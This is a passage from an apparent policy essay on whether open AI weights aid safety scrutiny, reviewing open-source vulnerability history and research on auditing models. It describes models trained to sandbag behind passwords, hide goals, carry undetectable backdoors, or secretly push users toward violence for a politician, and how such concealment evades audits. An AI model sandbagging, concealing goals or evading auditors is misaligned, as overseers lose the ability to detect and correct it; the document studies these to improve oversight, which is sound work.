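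Better information doesn't help when the person harmed isn't a customer. Askell and colleagues give the example of a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars for a possible brake fault that threatened pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyers. An AI model that helps a criminal attack a hospital is an extreme case, since the criminal is a satisfied user. Companies will tend to spend too little on preventing such harm unless they have to pay for it, and no company could pay for a large enough disaster.

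Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they gain a great deal from reaching the market early. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, industry rules, liability and market forces together make the companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products, which keeps competition from pushing safety below a certain level.

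## The record of open-source software

Advocates of open AI models take much of their confidence from open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Researchers have decades of evidence on whether people do read it. Open-source projects keep a public history of every change, so researchers can work out when a flaw entered the code and how long it was public before somebody reported it.

### How long flaws last in public code

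In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter traced the flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. They chose it because if scrutiny hadn't made OpenBSD safer over time, it probably hadn't made less careful projects safer either. They gathered 140 vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) reported between May 1998 and November 2005, and searched old versions of the code to find when each one first appeared. Eighty-seven were already there when the study period began, and half of those took at least 2.6 years to be found. The true median time is probably longer, because nobody could count the old flaws that were still undiscovered.

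Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model fitted to the reports put the expected rate at one every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end. It also estimated that people had found about 68% of the old flaws, which would leave roughly 40 undiscovered after seven and a half years. The slowdown fits Anderson's account, in which testing gradually uses up the flaws. But Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how many people were looking or how skilled they were, so some of the decline may reflect less searching.

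They were answering Rescorla, who in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years. If they do, finding and patching flaws hardly improves the program. Later studies also disagree with each other. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Apache Tomcat, and found no sign that fixes were slowing down. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became more secure with age, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. So old code can improve if people keep examining it, but every new feature needs to be examined from the start.

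More recent research has found that flaws survive at least as long. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) estimated that flaws last about four years on average in a group of large open-source projects, ranging from about two years in Chromium, the browser behind Google Chrome, to about seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. Attackers also have time to study the fixes, which often appear in a project's public code weeks or months before users receive them. About 7% of security fixes in open-source projects fail to remove the flaw completely.

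### Whether more eyes find more flaws

Meneely and Williams (2009) tested Raymond's saying about the number of eyeballs on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They compared the project's records of which developers had worked on each file with the kernel's known vulnerabilities. Files that separate, otherwise unconnected groups had worked on were more likely to contain a vulnerability. They took this as support for the saying, since developers who know one another's work catch more. But files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as files with fewer contributors. *Strengthening the empirical analysis of the relationship between Linus' Law and software* (2010) added the PHP programming language and the network tool Wireshark. In all three projects, files with six or more contributors were at least four times as likely to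 be vulnerable as files with fewer.

This doesn't mean that extra developers cause flaws, since important, complicated files both need more changes and attract more attackers. Meneely and Williams also counted people who changed the code, whereas the saying is about people who check it. Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014) tested the saying more directly in *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, using about 159,000 code reviews in Chromium. Files with more reviewers were still more likely to contain a vulnerability that the reviewers had missed, even allowing for file size. Files were less likely to contain one if their reviewers had previously helped fix vulnerabilities, so reviewers' experience seems to matter more for security than their number.

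The kind of flaw also matters. The Hacker News (2022), in an article that also promotes security tools, observed that developers do somewhat better with missing input checks, which usually involve a few lines in one function, than with flaws that are spread across a program or look like intended behaviour.

Unlike these studies, a series of papers by Guido Schryen, ending with *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (2011), compared open software with closed. Schryen studied eight open and nine closed programs, all widely used, and found no significant difference in how severe their published vulnerabilities were. How well a program was patched depended on the policy of the company or project, not on whether its code was public. With 17 programs, the comparison could have detected only a large difference, and published vulnerabilities leave out the ones nobody found. Still, the result counts against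 the view that openness by itself makes a program safer.

### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz

Three famous cases show how people come to find a flaw, and what happens afterwards.

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, which a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt traffic. One computer could send another a short message and ask for it back, to check that the connection was still alive. The request stated the message's length, but OpenSSL never compared that number with the real length. An attacker could send a single letter, state a length of 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys. One of OpenSSL's developers had reviewed and approved the code. The flaw was in public releases from March 2012 until April 2014, by which time a Google security engineer and the Finnish security company Codenomicon had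 found it independently. Both discoveries came from professionals whose employers paid for such work.

The software-security company Mend defended Raymond's saying in *Are All Bugs Shallow?* and blamed the way open-source projects are maintained. OpenSSL's history gives this explanation considerable support. The project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Within weeks of the Heartbleed disclosure, the Linux Foundation started the Core Infrastructure Initiative, to which about a dozen technology companies each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years. The money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an outside audit. By the end of 2016, monthly changes to the code had tripled, the code had become less complex, and people had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities.

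Defenders of openness can fairly reply that public scrutiny works when somebody pays for it. OpenSSL alone cannot prove this, because Heartbleed brought the project attention as well as money. It does show that software may have few known flaws only because nobody has been looking for them. The project still missed flaws after its funding improved. Anthropic (2026) lists a critical vulnerability in OpenSSL among the findings from its AI-assisted searches.

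We can learn more about correction from Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, which is a free library that many Java programs use to keep logs of what they do. In 2013 its volunteer developers accepted a feature that could fetch code from another computer when certain text appeared in a log entry. An attacker who got that text into a log, for instance by typing it into a game's chat box, could take over the machine. Eight years passed before a member of Alibaba's cloud security team reported the flaw in November 2021. The volunteers published a fix within weeks, but it was incomplete and they had to issue several more.

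Vulnerable copies of Log4j remained in use for years, even though everybody with an interest in safety wanted the flaw fixed. In July 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board expected some to survive for a decade or longer. The security company Veracode examined about 38,000 applications using Log4j in late 2023 and found that 2.8% still ran a version open to Log4Shell. Another 32% ran an older branch that had received no security fixes since 2015. Sonatype, which runs the main download site for Java libraries, counted about 40 million downloads of versions vulnerable to Log4Shell in 2025, or 13% of all Log4j downloads. Not every download ends up in a running program, so this figure is not directly comparable with Veracode's. Much of the problem was that Log4j was built into other software, so many owners did not know they had it.

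The flaw in xz, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, was deliberate. From late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent useful contributions, while other accounts pressed the tool's tired volunteer maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in February 2024, released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let its author into many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor about five weeks later, after noticing that remote logins took half a second longer than usual. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but hardly any stable ones.

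Both sides can cite the xz backdoor as evidence. Because the source code was available, Freund could trace the delay to its cause, and he could publish the result without anyone's permission. But he was investigating a slow login, not reviewing xz. Reading the project's public code would not have revealed the backdoor, because Jia Tan had hidden the malicious part in binary test files and put the instructions that activated it only in the packaged release. The project's openness had also let Jia Tan, a stranger, become its maintainer.

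### The searches of 2026

Researchers could once count only the flaws that people had found, but AI models that search code now give some idea of what people missed. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations to examine their own software. By late May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). This total doesn't measure what readers of public code had overlooked, because the partners' software includes both open projects, such as Mozilla's Firefox, and closed ones, and Anthropic has not published the split.

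It counts its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects separately. By May the models had produced 23,019 possible vulnerabilities there, and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded how many reports had reached the projects by then, and Anthropic has since updated the count:

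| Open-source code | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number of reported but unpatched vulnerabilities tripled to about 4,460.

Some of the reports are weaker than the totals suggest. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and bugs that a project does not intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). More than 3,000 reports also went to the projects without an independent check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. Nineteen of those weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according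 to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). People have examined curl intensively for years, so these results may reflect good earlier review as much as poor AI reports.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. The security company counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. It also traced 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of attacks on only two. Most may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have fixed them first. Bruce Schneier, who signed Mozilla's statement on openness in 2023, complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that outsiders had to take the data on trust.

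Z.ai announced a similar search in August, when it introduced GLM-5.3. It reported 2,436 vulnerabilities across 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). SC Media describes 1,097 of the vulnerabilities as medium to high in severity, whereas Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes more than 1,000 as high or critical. Nearly all seem to have been in open-source code. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes the 269 projects as open source, although Axios names VMware, which sells mostly closed software but publishes some open code. The model had human help. One security firm submitted 56% of the findings and a laboratory at Tsinghua University submitted another 325, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*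 (2026).

Even with a generous allowance for false alarms, thousands of real flaws had survived in code that anyone could read, including one from the mid-1980s, before Linux existed. This makes it hard to maintain that enough competent people had been examining open-source software in general, as step 2 of the argument requires. But the searches don't show that earlier review was useless, because a model could not find flaws that people had already removed. They also don't show that closed code is any better, since Anthropic's partners each found hundreds of serious flaws in software that their own staff had written and tested.

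Finding vulnerabilities no longer delays repairs as much as it once did. Models can now do much of the searching, for attackers as well as defenders, but people still have to do most of the checking and fixing. By October, Anthropic's reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of 29,000 possible vulnerabilities. The company then offered projects a free scanner whose results they can sort themselves, as described in Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). VulnCheck objects that this moves the work onto maintainers, some of whom had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

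Repairs can go quickly when a company has staff to do them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers using another of Anthropic's models patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the customers fixing their own code. By October, Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary that sells open-source software, had repaired 400 open-source vulnerabilities through its Lightwell project (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*).

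Mozilla pays people to repair Firefox's public code. Volunteers who maintain other public code can't keep up with vulnerability reports in the same way. The OpenJS Foundation, which handles these reports for many JavaScript projects, stopped all security work for almost three weeks in September and October to give people a rest. Gascón (2026) explained in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the sorting and patching there.

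### Code and weights

Parts of this record apply quite directly to AI. The programs that load and run a model, and the training code of a fully open model, are ordinary software with ordinary flaws and patches. The Chromium result probably applies too, so a few specialists in dangerous model behaviour may be more useful than thousands of casual users. Someone will have to pay those specialists, or free riding will be as much of a problem as it was for OpenSSL.

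As Hinton objected, nobody can scrutinize a model itself the way reviewers scrutinize source code. An experienced reviewer could have found Heartbleed by reading the code, because the line that copied the message had no check before it. Testers of a model have to try inputs and examine the outputs, or use research methods that so far explain only parts of what happens inside a model. The closest software parallel is the binary file in xz, which Jia Tan used because people don't review such files by reading them. Freund found that backdoor by investigating slow logins, but a hidden behaviour trained into a model need not cause any delay, since a typical model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each word whatever it is writing.

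Repairing a model also differs from repairing software. The Heartbleed patch made OpenSSL ignore any message whose stated length was longer than its actual contents, which blocked every version of the attack. A developer who wants a model to stop giving a dangerous answer usually has to train it further, which changes many weights at once. The model may still give the answer when the question is worded differently, and it may get worse at something unrelated. The developer can only find out by testing it again.

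A software project also normally has a main version, from which repairs pass to everyone who installs updates. Open-weight models have no equivalent once people start changing them. A hospital that has fine-tuned a model on its own records usually cannot merge the developer's improved weights into its copy the way a programmer would merge a patch, so it has to start from the new release and repeat the fine-tuning. That is more work than a company faces when it updates a copy of Log4j buried in its software. People who misuse a model will also refuse the repair, whereas hardly anyone wanted to keep the Log4Shell vulnerability.

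Flaws in open-source software have typically lasted for years, while open-weight models often have successors within months. If people found dangerous behaviour in models as slowly as they found flaws in OpenBSD, most discoveries would come after ordinary users had switched to newer models. Testing a model can be much faster, however, because anyone can start questioning it within minutes of downloading it.

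## Experiments on what access to a model lets outsiders find

People can also start questioning a closed model within minutes by signing up for the service. Open weights therefore improve inspection only if they help outsiders find things that questioning would miss. Researchers have tested this by planting flaws in models and asking investigators to look for them without knowing what they are. The weights do help, but so far mostly because investigators can prompt the model in unusual ways or train it further, and less because they can look inside it.

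### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguished four main kinds of access:

| Access | What the investigator gets | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to any questions the investigator sends | Standard tests, hand-written attacks, attacks developed on another model |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by that information |
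| White-box | The weights, the activity inside the model, and freedom to fine-tune it | Automated searches for inputs that cause failures, study of internal mechanisms, training that brings out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Tracing a problem to the data or to a decision by the developer |

An ordinary customer of a closed model has black-box access. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access, and a fully open model also provides much of the outside-the-box information. But a company can let chosen investigators run any analysis they like on its own machines without letting them copy the weights. So evidence that investigators need access to the weights is not by itself evidence that a company should publish them.

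Casper and colleagues argued that a model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so investigators who can only query it (black-box access) have to guess which queries matter and will tend to miss rare failures. A developer who knows the tests can also train a model to pass them without removing the underlying flaw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, on the grounds that it shows how the system would behave in practice, works with the same methods on any kind of model, and carries less risk than deeper access.

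More recent proposals also cover the company behind the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) described four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks or months questioning several versions of a system, with its safety filters on and off. They can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests but can't detect deliberate concealment. The second level takes months and adds partial internal access, staff interviews and records of past incidents, so auditors can check whether a company follows its own policies. The third involves years of white-box access to all the company's models, and the fourth is meant to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues did not consider the top two levels feasible yet. They very roughly estimated that these would cost several million dollars a year, compared with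 $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level audit.

Open weights do not fit neatly into this scheme. Anyone who downloads a model gets the kind of technical access that Brundage and colleagues reserve for the third level, but none of the interviews or incident records required for the second. They also learn nothing from the download about the developer's unreleased models, which may be riskier. However, everyone who downloads it can examine the same model, whereas outsiders testing a closed model may not know whether customers are using the same version with the same filters.

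Even official testers get uneven access to closed models. When Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for AISI, they could read the full reasoning that Anthropic's models wrote before answering, but they could not do so for OpenAI's GPT-5.

### Searching for a planted flaw

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, then asked four teams to investigate. The goal was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a model is scored during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

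Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. So Anthropic repeated it with AI agents as the investigators. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The key tools were those that interpret the model's internal activity and a search through its training data, neither of which an ordinary customer has. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse elsewhere.

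AISI set a harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which studied models that hide their abilities during tests, known as sandbagging. One team of three or four people prepared five models, and another team of the same size had to identify which were sandbagging. Two of them were: Cedar imitated a much weaker model unless given a password first, and Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of available tools had its usual layout. The other three were honest models included to cause false alarms. One overused double negatives, one sometimes switched languages, and one was a small model padded with extra layers that did nothing.

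The investigators had the weights from the start, but for the first 160 person-hours they were not allowed to train the models. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar was fit for use.

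They then had another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models. This raised their score to two out of five, below the 2.5 that tossing a coin for each model would average. They caught Cedar and cleared one honest model, but became less sure about Oak and so got it wrong.

Training was nonetheless the most useful method. Training on one correct example of the task restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues think the investigators would probably have caught Oak if they had had time to train it on a hacking challenge. Training can still answer the more practical question of what a model can do, whether or not it was sandbagging. The method requires a correct example of the same kind of task, because training on other tasks did not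 work. These results also come from one team's attempt at one set of models, and password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag on their own.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on a larger scale using AuditBench, a set of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

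| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and unusual prompts that the agent wrote itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and many unusual prompts written by a second AI model | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat and tools that read or alter internal activity (average of five) | about 35% |

White-box tools raised the average from 40% with chat to 47% for one group of models, but made results worse for two others. Agents using one of these tools found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 with chat alone and 15 with the best prompting tools. No white-box tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, but agents using one prompting tool found this behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version.

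The agents often had the evidence but misread it. When they investigated a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool pointed to features of programming competitions, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. These results therefore reflect current tools and agents as much as what the weights contain. More recently, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents with tools for reading internal activity explained models' behaviour no better than agents that read only the transcript.

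*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes one exception, a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed that the model was aware of being tested when it hadn't said so.

### Why prompting can still require the weights

The best prompting tools in AuditBench did more than ask questions, so their success doesn't show that outsiders could do nearly as well with a closed model. One tool wrote the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue. Another made the model write the user's next message, on the theory that the model had learned to keep secrets only in its own role. The most successful tool gave the model plain text to complete, without the usual conversation format.

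Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested similar methods on models with secrets, such as a forbidden word or the user's gender. The first two methods were the most effective, and white-box tools helped less. Cywiński and colleagues call all such prompting black-box because it involves only text input and output, but they note that some of it needs more than standard access. A company running a closed model decides which of these methods its service allows, while someone with the weights can use them all.

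Even unrestricted prompting may fail if investigators don't know what to look for. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to secretly serve one politician. When a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. They did so in about 70% of such test conversations and otherwise behaved almost exactly as they had before the training.

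Lamerton and Roger tried to expose models' loyalty to a politician with five prompting methods, including some that start the model's answer for it. None worked when the investigators knew only that a model might have a loyalty, or when they knew what kind of conversation would activate it. When the investigators knew the politician's name, the methods worked in 0% to 17% of attempts, depending on the method and the model.

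Investigators do much better when a model does not conceal its behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an AI agent looked for models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company but not to hide the sabotage. They caught all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

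Outsiders sometimes miss a flaw because they have poor tools or too little time, but some flaws may be impossible for them to find. A backdoor in a model is a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest developer can sometimes hide one so well that no feasible examination will reveal it. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell applicants a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval, and the model would still pass every test the bank runs.

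They proved two main results, both about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The first holds for any classifier, but only against investigators with black-box access. If digital signatures of the kind used to authenticate messages are secure, an investigator without a secret key can't use any practical amount of computing to find even one input for which the altered model and the original give different answers. Someone with the weights might still be able to find one.

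The second result is that even investigators with full access, including the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training, cannot tell a model with a backdoor from one without. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple ways of training a classifier, not for large language models. The proof also relies on a common assumption in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve.

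Neither result shows how common such backdoors are, or applies to flaws that arise by accident. Together they mean that no method of examining models is guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model. If users distrust a developer, outsiders who find no backdoor can't completely reassure them that none exists, even when the outsiders have the weights.

Attackers face limits too. In many attacks on language models, the attacker only adds examples to the training data that teach the model when to misbehave. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender with the weights can work out the rule behind such a backdoor from as many labelled examples as the attacker used. This is possible because the defender can learn the rule from examples in the same way the model did. The proof doesn't contradict the second result of Goldwasser and colleagues,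 because their backdoors enter through the random numbers. The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, and so must already have some idea that there is a backdoor.

### What training data adds

Lamerton and Roger found the secret loyalty much more easily when they examined the training data instead of the model. They mixed the harmful conversations with ordinary ones, drew 100 at random and asked another AI model to rate how worrying each one was. When one in eight conversations was harmful, seven of the 100 got the highest rating, and five of those seven were harmful. When about one in 32 was harmful, three got the highest rating, and one of those three was harmful. One such conversation could be enough to start an investigation, and it would probably reveal the politician's name, which the prompting methods had needed.

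An investigator could do the same with a fully open model such as Olmo, but usually not with one that is only open-weight. Real training sets are much larger, though, and the harmful part can be tiny. Lamerton and Roger cite a finding that about 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a model with up to 13 billion weights. If those were hidden among a million documents, a random sample of 100 would have only a 2.5% chance of including one. Investigators would have to search all the data, as Anthropic's agents did in the hidden-goal game. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers may be able to write training examples that look harmless but pass on the behaviour.

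Published data and code also make it possible to repeat the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that someone other than the trainer could supply the random numbers, so that the trainer could not hide their second kind of backdoor in them. Outsiders could in principle retrain a fully open model with their own random numbers, although few could afford to do so for a large one.

### From open models to closed ones

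Much of this research depends on open models, because outsiders can't plant flaws in a closed one without its developer's help. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the most capable ones. If what they learn also applies to closed models, open release contributes to the oversight of both.

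Some methods seem to work on both closed and open models. In their hidden-goal study, Anthropic's researchers introduced the technique of making a model write the user's messages, and Cywiński and colleagues then found it highly effective on open models from Google and Meta. Tools that break a model's internal activity into recognisable features have been less consistent. According to Lamerton and Roger, they could recover the hidden goal in Anthropic's model, but Sheshadri and colleagues found them of little benefit on any group of Llama models. The models' flaws and the investigators also differed between studies, so openness may have had nothing to do with either outcome.

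AuditBench gives a stronger reason for caution. All the models in its main comparison began as the same version of Llama, yet white-box tools that helped with one group did harm with others, only because Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the groups differently. A closed model differs from an open one in far more ways than these groups differed from each other, and outsiders rarely know the details of its training.

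How easily outsiders can check whether a finding about an open model also holds for a closed one depends on the finding. If a certain wording makes the open model misbehave, anyone can try the same wording on the closed one. If the closed model doesn't misbehave, they can't tell whether the model resisted or a filter blocked the request. Casper, Kolt and colleagues pointed out that black-box access doesn't let outsiders study the model and the filter separately. If the finding is about activity inside the open model, only the closed model's developer, or someone the developer gives access to the model's internals, can look for the same activity in the closed model.

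## Surveys of how much checking open models receive

The investigators in these experiments had a defined task, time to work on it and good reason to think that something was hidden, none of which comes with an ordinary open-weight release. Several groups have tried to measure how much testing and documentation open models get in practice. They mostly count what developers publish about their own models, because nobody records what other people do with the models after downloading them.

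### Tests that developers report

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a systematic review for the American research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argued that existing evaluation practices, largely designed for closed models, fail to account for the particular risks of open weights. They proposed four approaches proportional to those risks (PE1 to PE4) and used them as criteria to assess 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

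Stephen Casper, one of the four reviewers, and other researchers had already argued in a paper on open-weight risk management that open models need their own tests because users can remove their safeguards. They argue that these tests have to cover how a model behaves after tampering, which includes fine-tuning it, merging it with another model, or compressing its weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model.

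Casper and colleagues also checked what popular developers had reported. They took the ten organisations whose models had the most downloads on Hugging Face by October 2025, chose the most downloaded 2025 model from each, and searched its technical documents for five kinds of safeguard:

| Safeguard | Models whose documents mention it (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Removing unsafe material from the training data | 6 |
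| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Methods for tracing copies and modified versions | 0 |

The count of six is generous, because Alibaba and Google gave the subject one to three sentences each, and some of the other developers described later safety training instead of filtering the original data. Filtering seems to last longer than safety training. The Singapore document cites an experiment in which removing text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to learning about those hazards through fine-tuning than the usual safety training did.

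The one model with reported tampering tests was OpenAI's gpt-oss. Before releasing it, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger version for harmful purposes to see how dangerous it could become, and asked outsiders to comment on the method. One of them, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2025), made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, and METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent. Outside scrutiny improved the test, but the model's openness contributed little, because OpenAI chose the reviewers and consulted them before releasing the weights, as it could have done for a closed model.

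These counts cover only what developers report, and some developers may have run tests they never described. Outsiders may also have tested a model independently after its release. The families that missed RAND's criteria were not necessarily dangerous, since a small model with little dangerous ability hardly needs an expensive attempt to make it more dangerous. This reasoning is weaker for DeepSeek-R1, which Casper and colleagues describe as close to the frontier, yet its documents mentioned none of the five safeguards.

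The US government's voluntary review of new AI models seems to leave out open-weight ones, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). The developer Z.ai mentioned none of the five safeguards in its 2025 documents for GLM-4.5, but a year later its staff helped write the risk framework by Tse and colleagues, which calls for more cautious testing of open-weight models than of closed ones.

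### What open developers disclose

Outsiders who want to check a model also need information that doesn't come with the weights, such as where the training data came from and which risks the developer tested for. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they had disclosed each of 100 such items about their main model. The average score was 41, down from 58 the year before, though the 2025 index also had stricter criteria for several items.

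The five companies with open-weight models averaged 50, and the eight with closed models averaged 35. But IBM's record score of 95 accounts for much of the gap. The median open developer scored 32, below the closed median of 37. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which Wan and colleagues describe as arguably the most prominent open developers of 2025, averaged only 30.

Averages calculated from the index's scores by topic show where open developers do better:

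| Share of items disclosed | All 5 open developers | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta | All 8 closed developers | Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company got its training data | 52% | 22% | 18% | 17% |
| Computing power used in training | 40% | 26% | 17% | 0% |
| Basic facts about the model | 80% | 75% | 13% | 13% |
| Risks and how the company tested for them | 40% | 13% | 28% | 60% |
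| Safeguards and how well they work | 32% | 7% | 40% | 80% |
| Monitoring after release | 40% | 10% | 45% | 64% |

Open developers disclose more about how they built their models, but the three prominent ones disclose much less than Anthropic and OpenAI about their models' risks. This is partly because a company that has released its weights can't monitor most of the people using them. But it can still publish its own risk tests. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could repeat, and no company disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data.

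The monitoring items also cover how developers handle flaws found by outsiders, including whether they have a reporting process, a reward programme and a policy on legal action over good-faith testing. Alibaba and DeepSeek scored zero on all seven monitoring items. Casper and colleagues add that some major open-weight developers use legal terms or technical obstacles against good-faith tests of their safeguards. Someone who downloads such a model can inspect it freely but may have no clear way to report a flaw, and may have reason not to report it.

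An index of disclosure doesn't measure whether a company's tests were any good, and a company can earn a point by clearly describing a weak policy. Wan and colleagues also left out nonprofit developers such as Ai2, whose Olmo models would presumably have scored well. Zhipu didn't reply to their invitation, and Microsoft and Nvidia declined. They had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. A Chinese speaker searched further, but they acknowledge that they may still have missed material that is hard to find in English. The models date from the first half of 2025. A more recent review of 13 organisations, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), found uneven progress in public reporting while companies increasingly share information in private.

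The European Open Source AI Index, a database that receives Dutch research funding, assesses whether models described as open really are. Under the principles in Blankvoort's (2025) guide for the index, only a fully open model qualifies, and few well-known models come close. In August 2026, Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which requires enough detail about the training data to reproduce the work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none supplied it. Some complete releases exist, such as Olmo and a Swiss national model trained on public supercomputers.

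Blankvoort illustrates the value of open data with LAION-5B, a public collection of images that many developers used to train image generators. Outsiders could audit the training data of many major image models at once by inspecting this collection, which they couldn't have done with access to the weights alone. Still, a high openness rating means only that people could examine a model, whether or not anyone has.

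### Two million models

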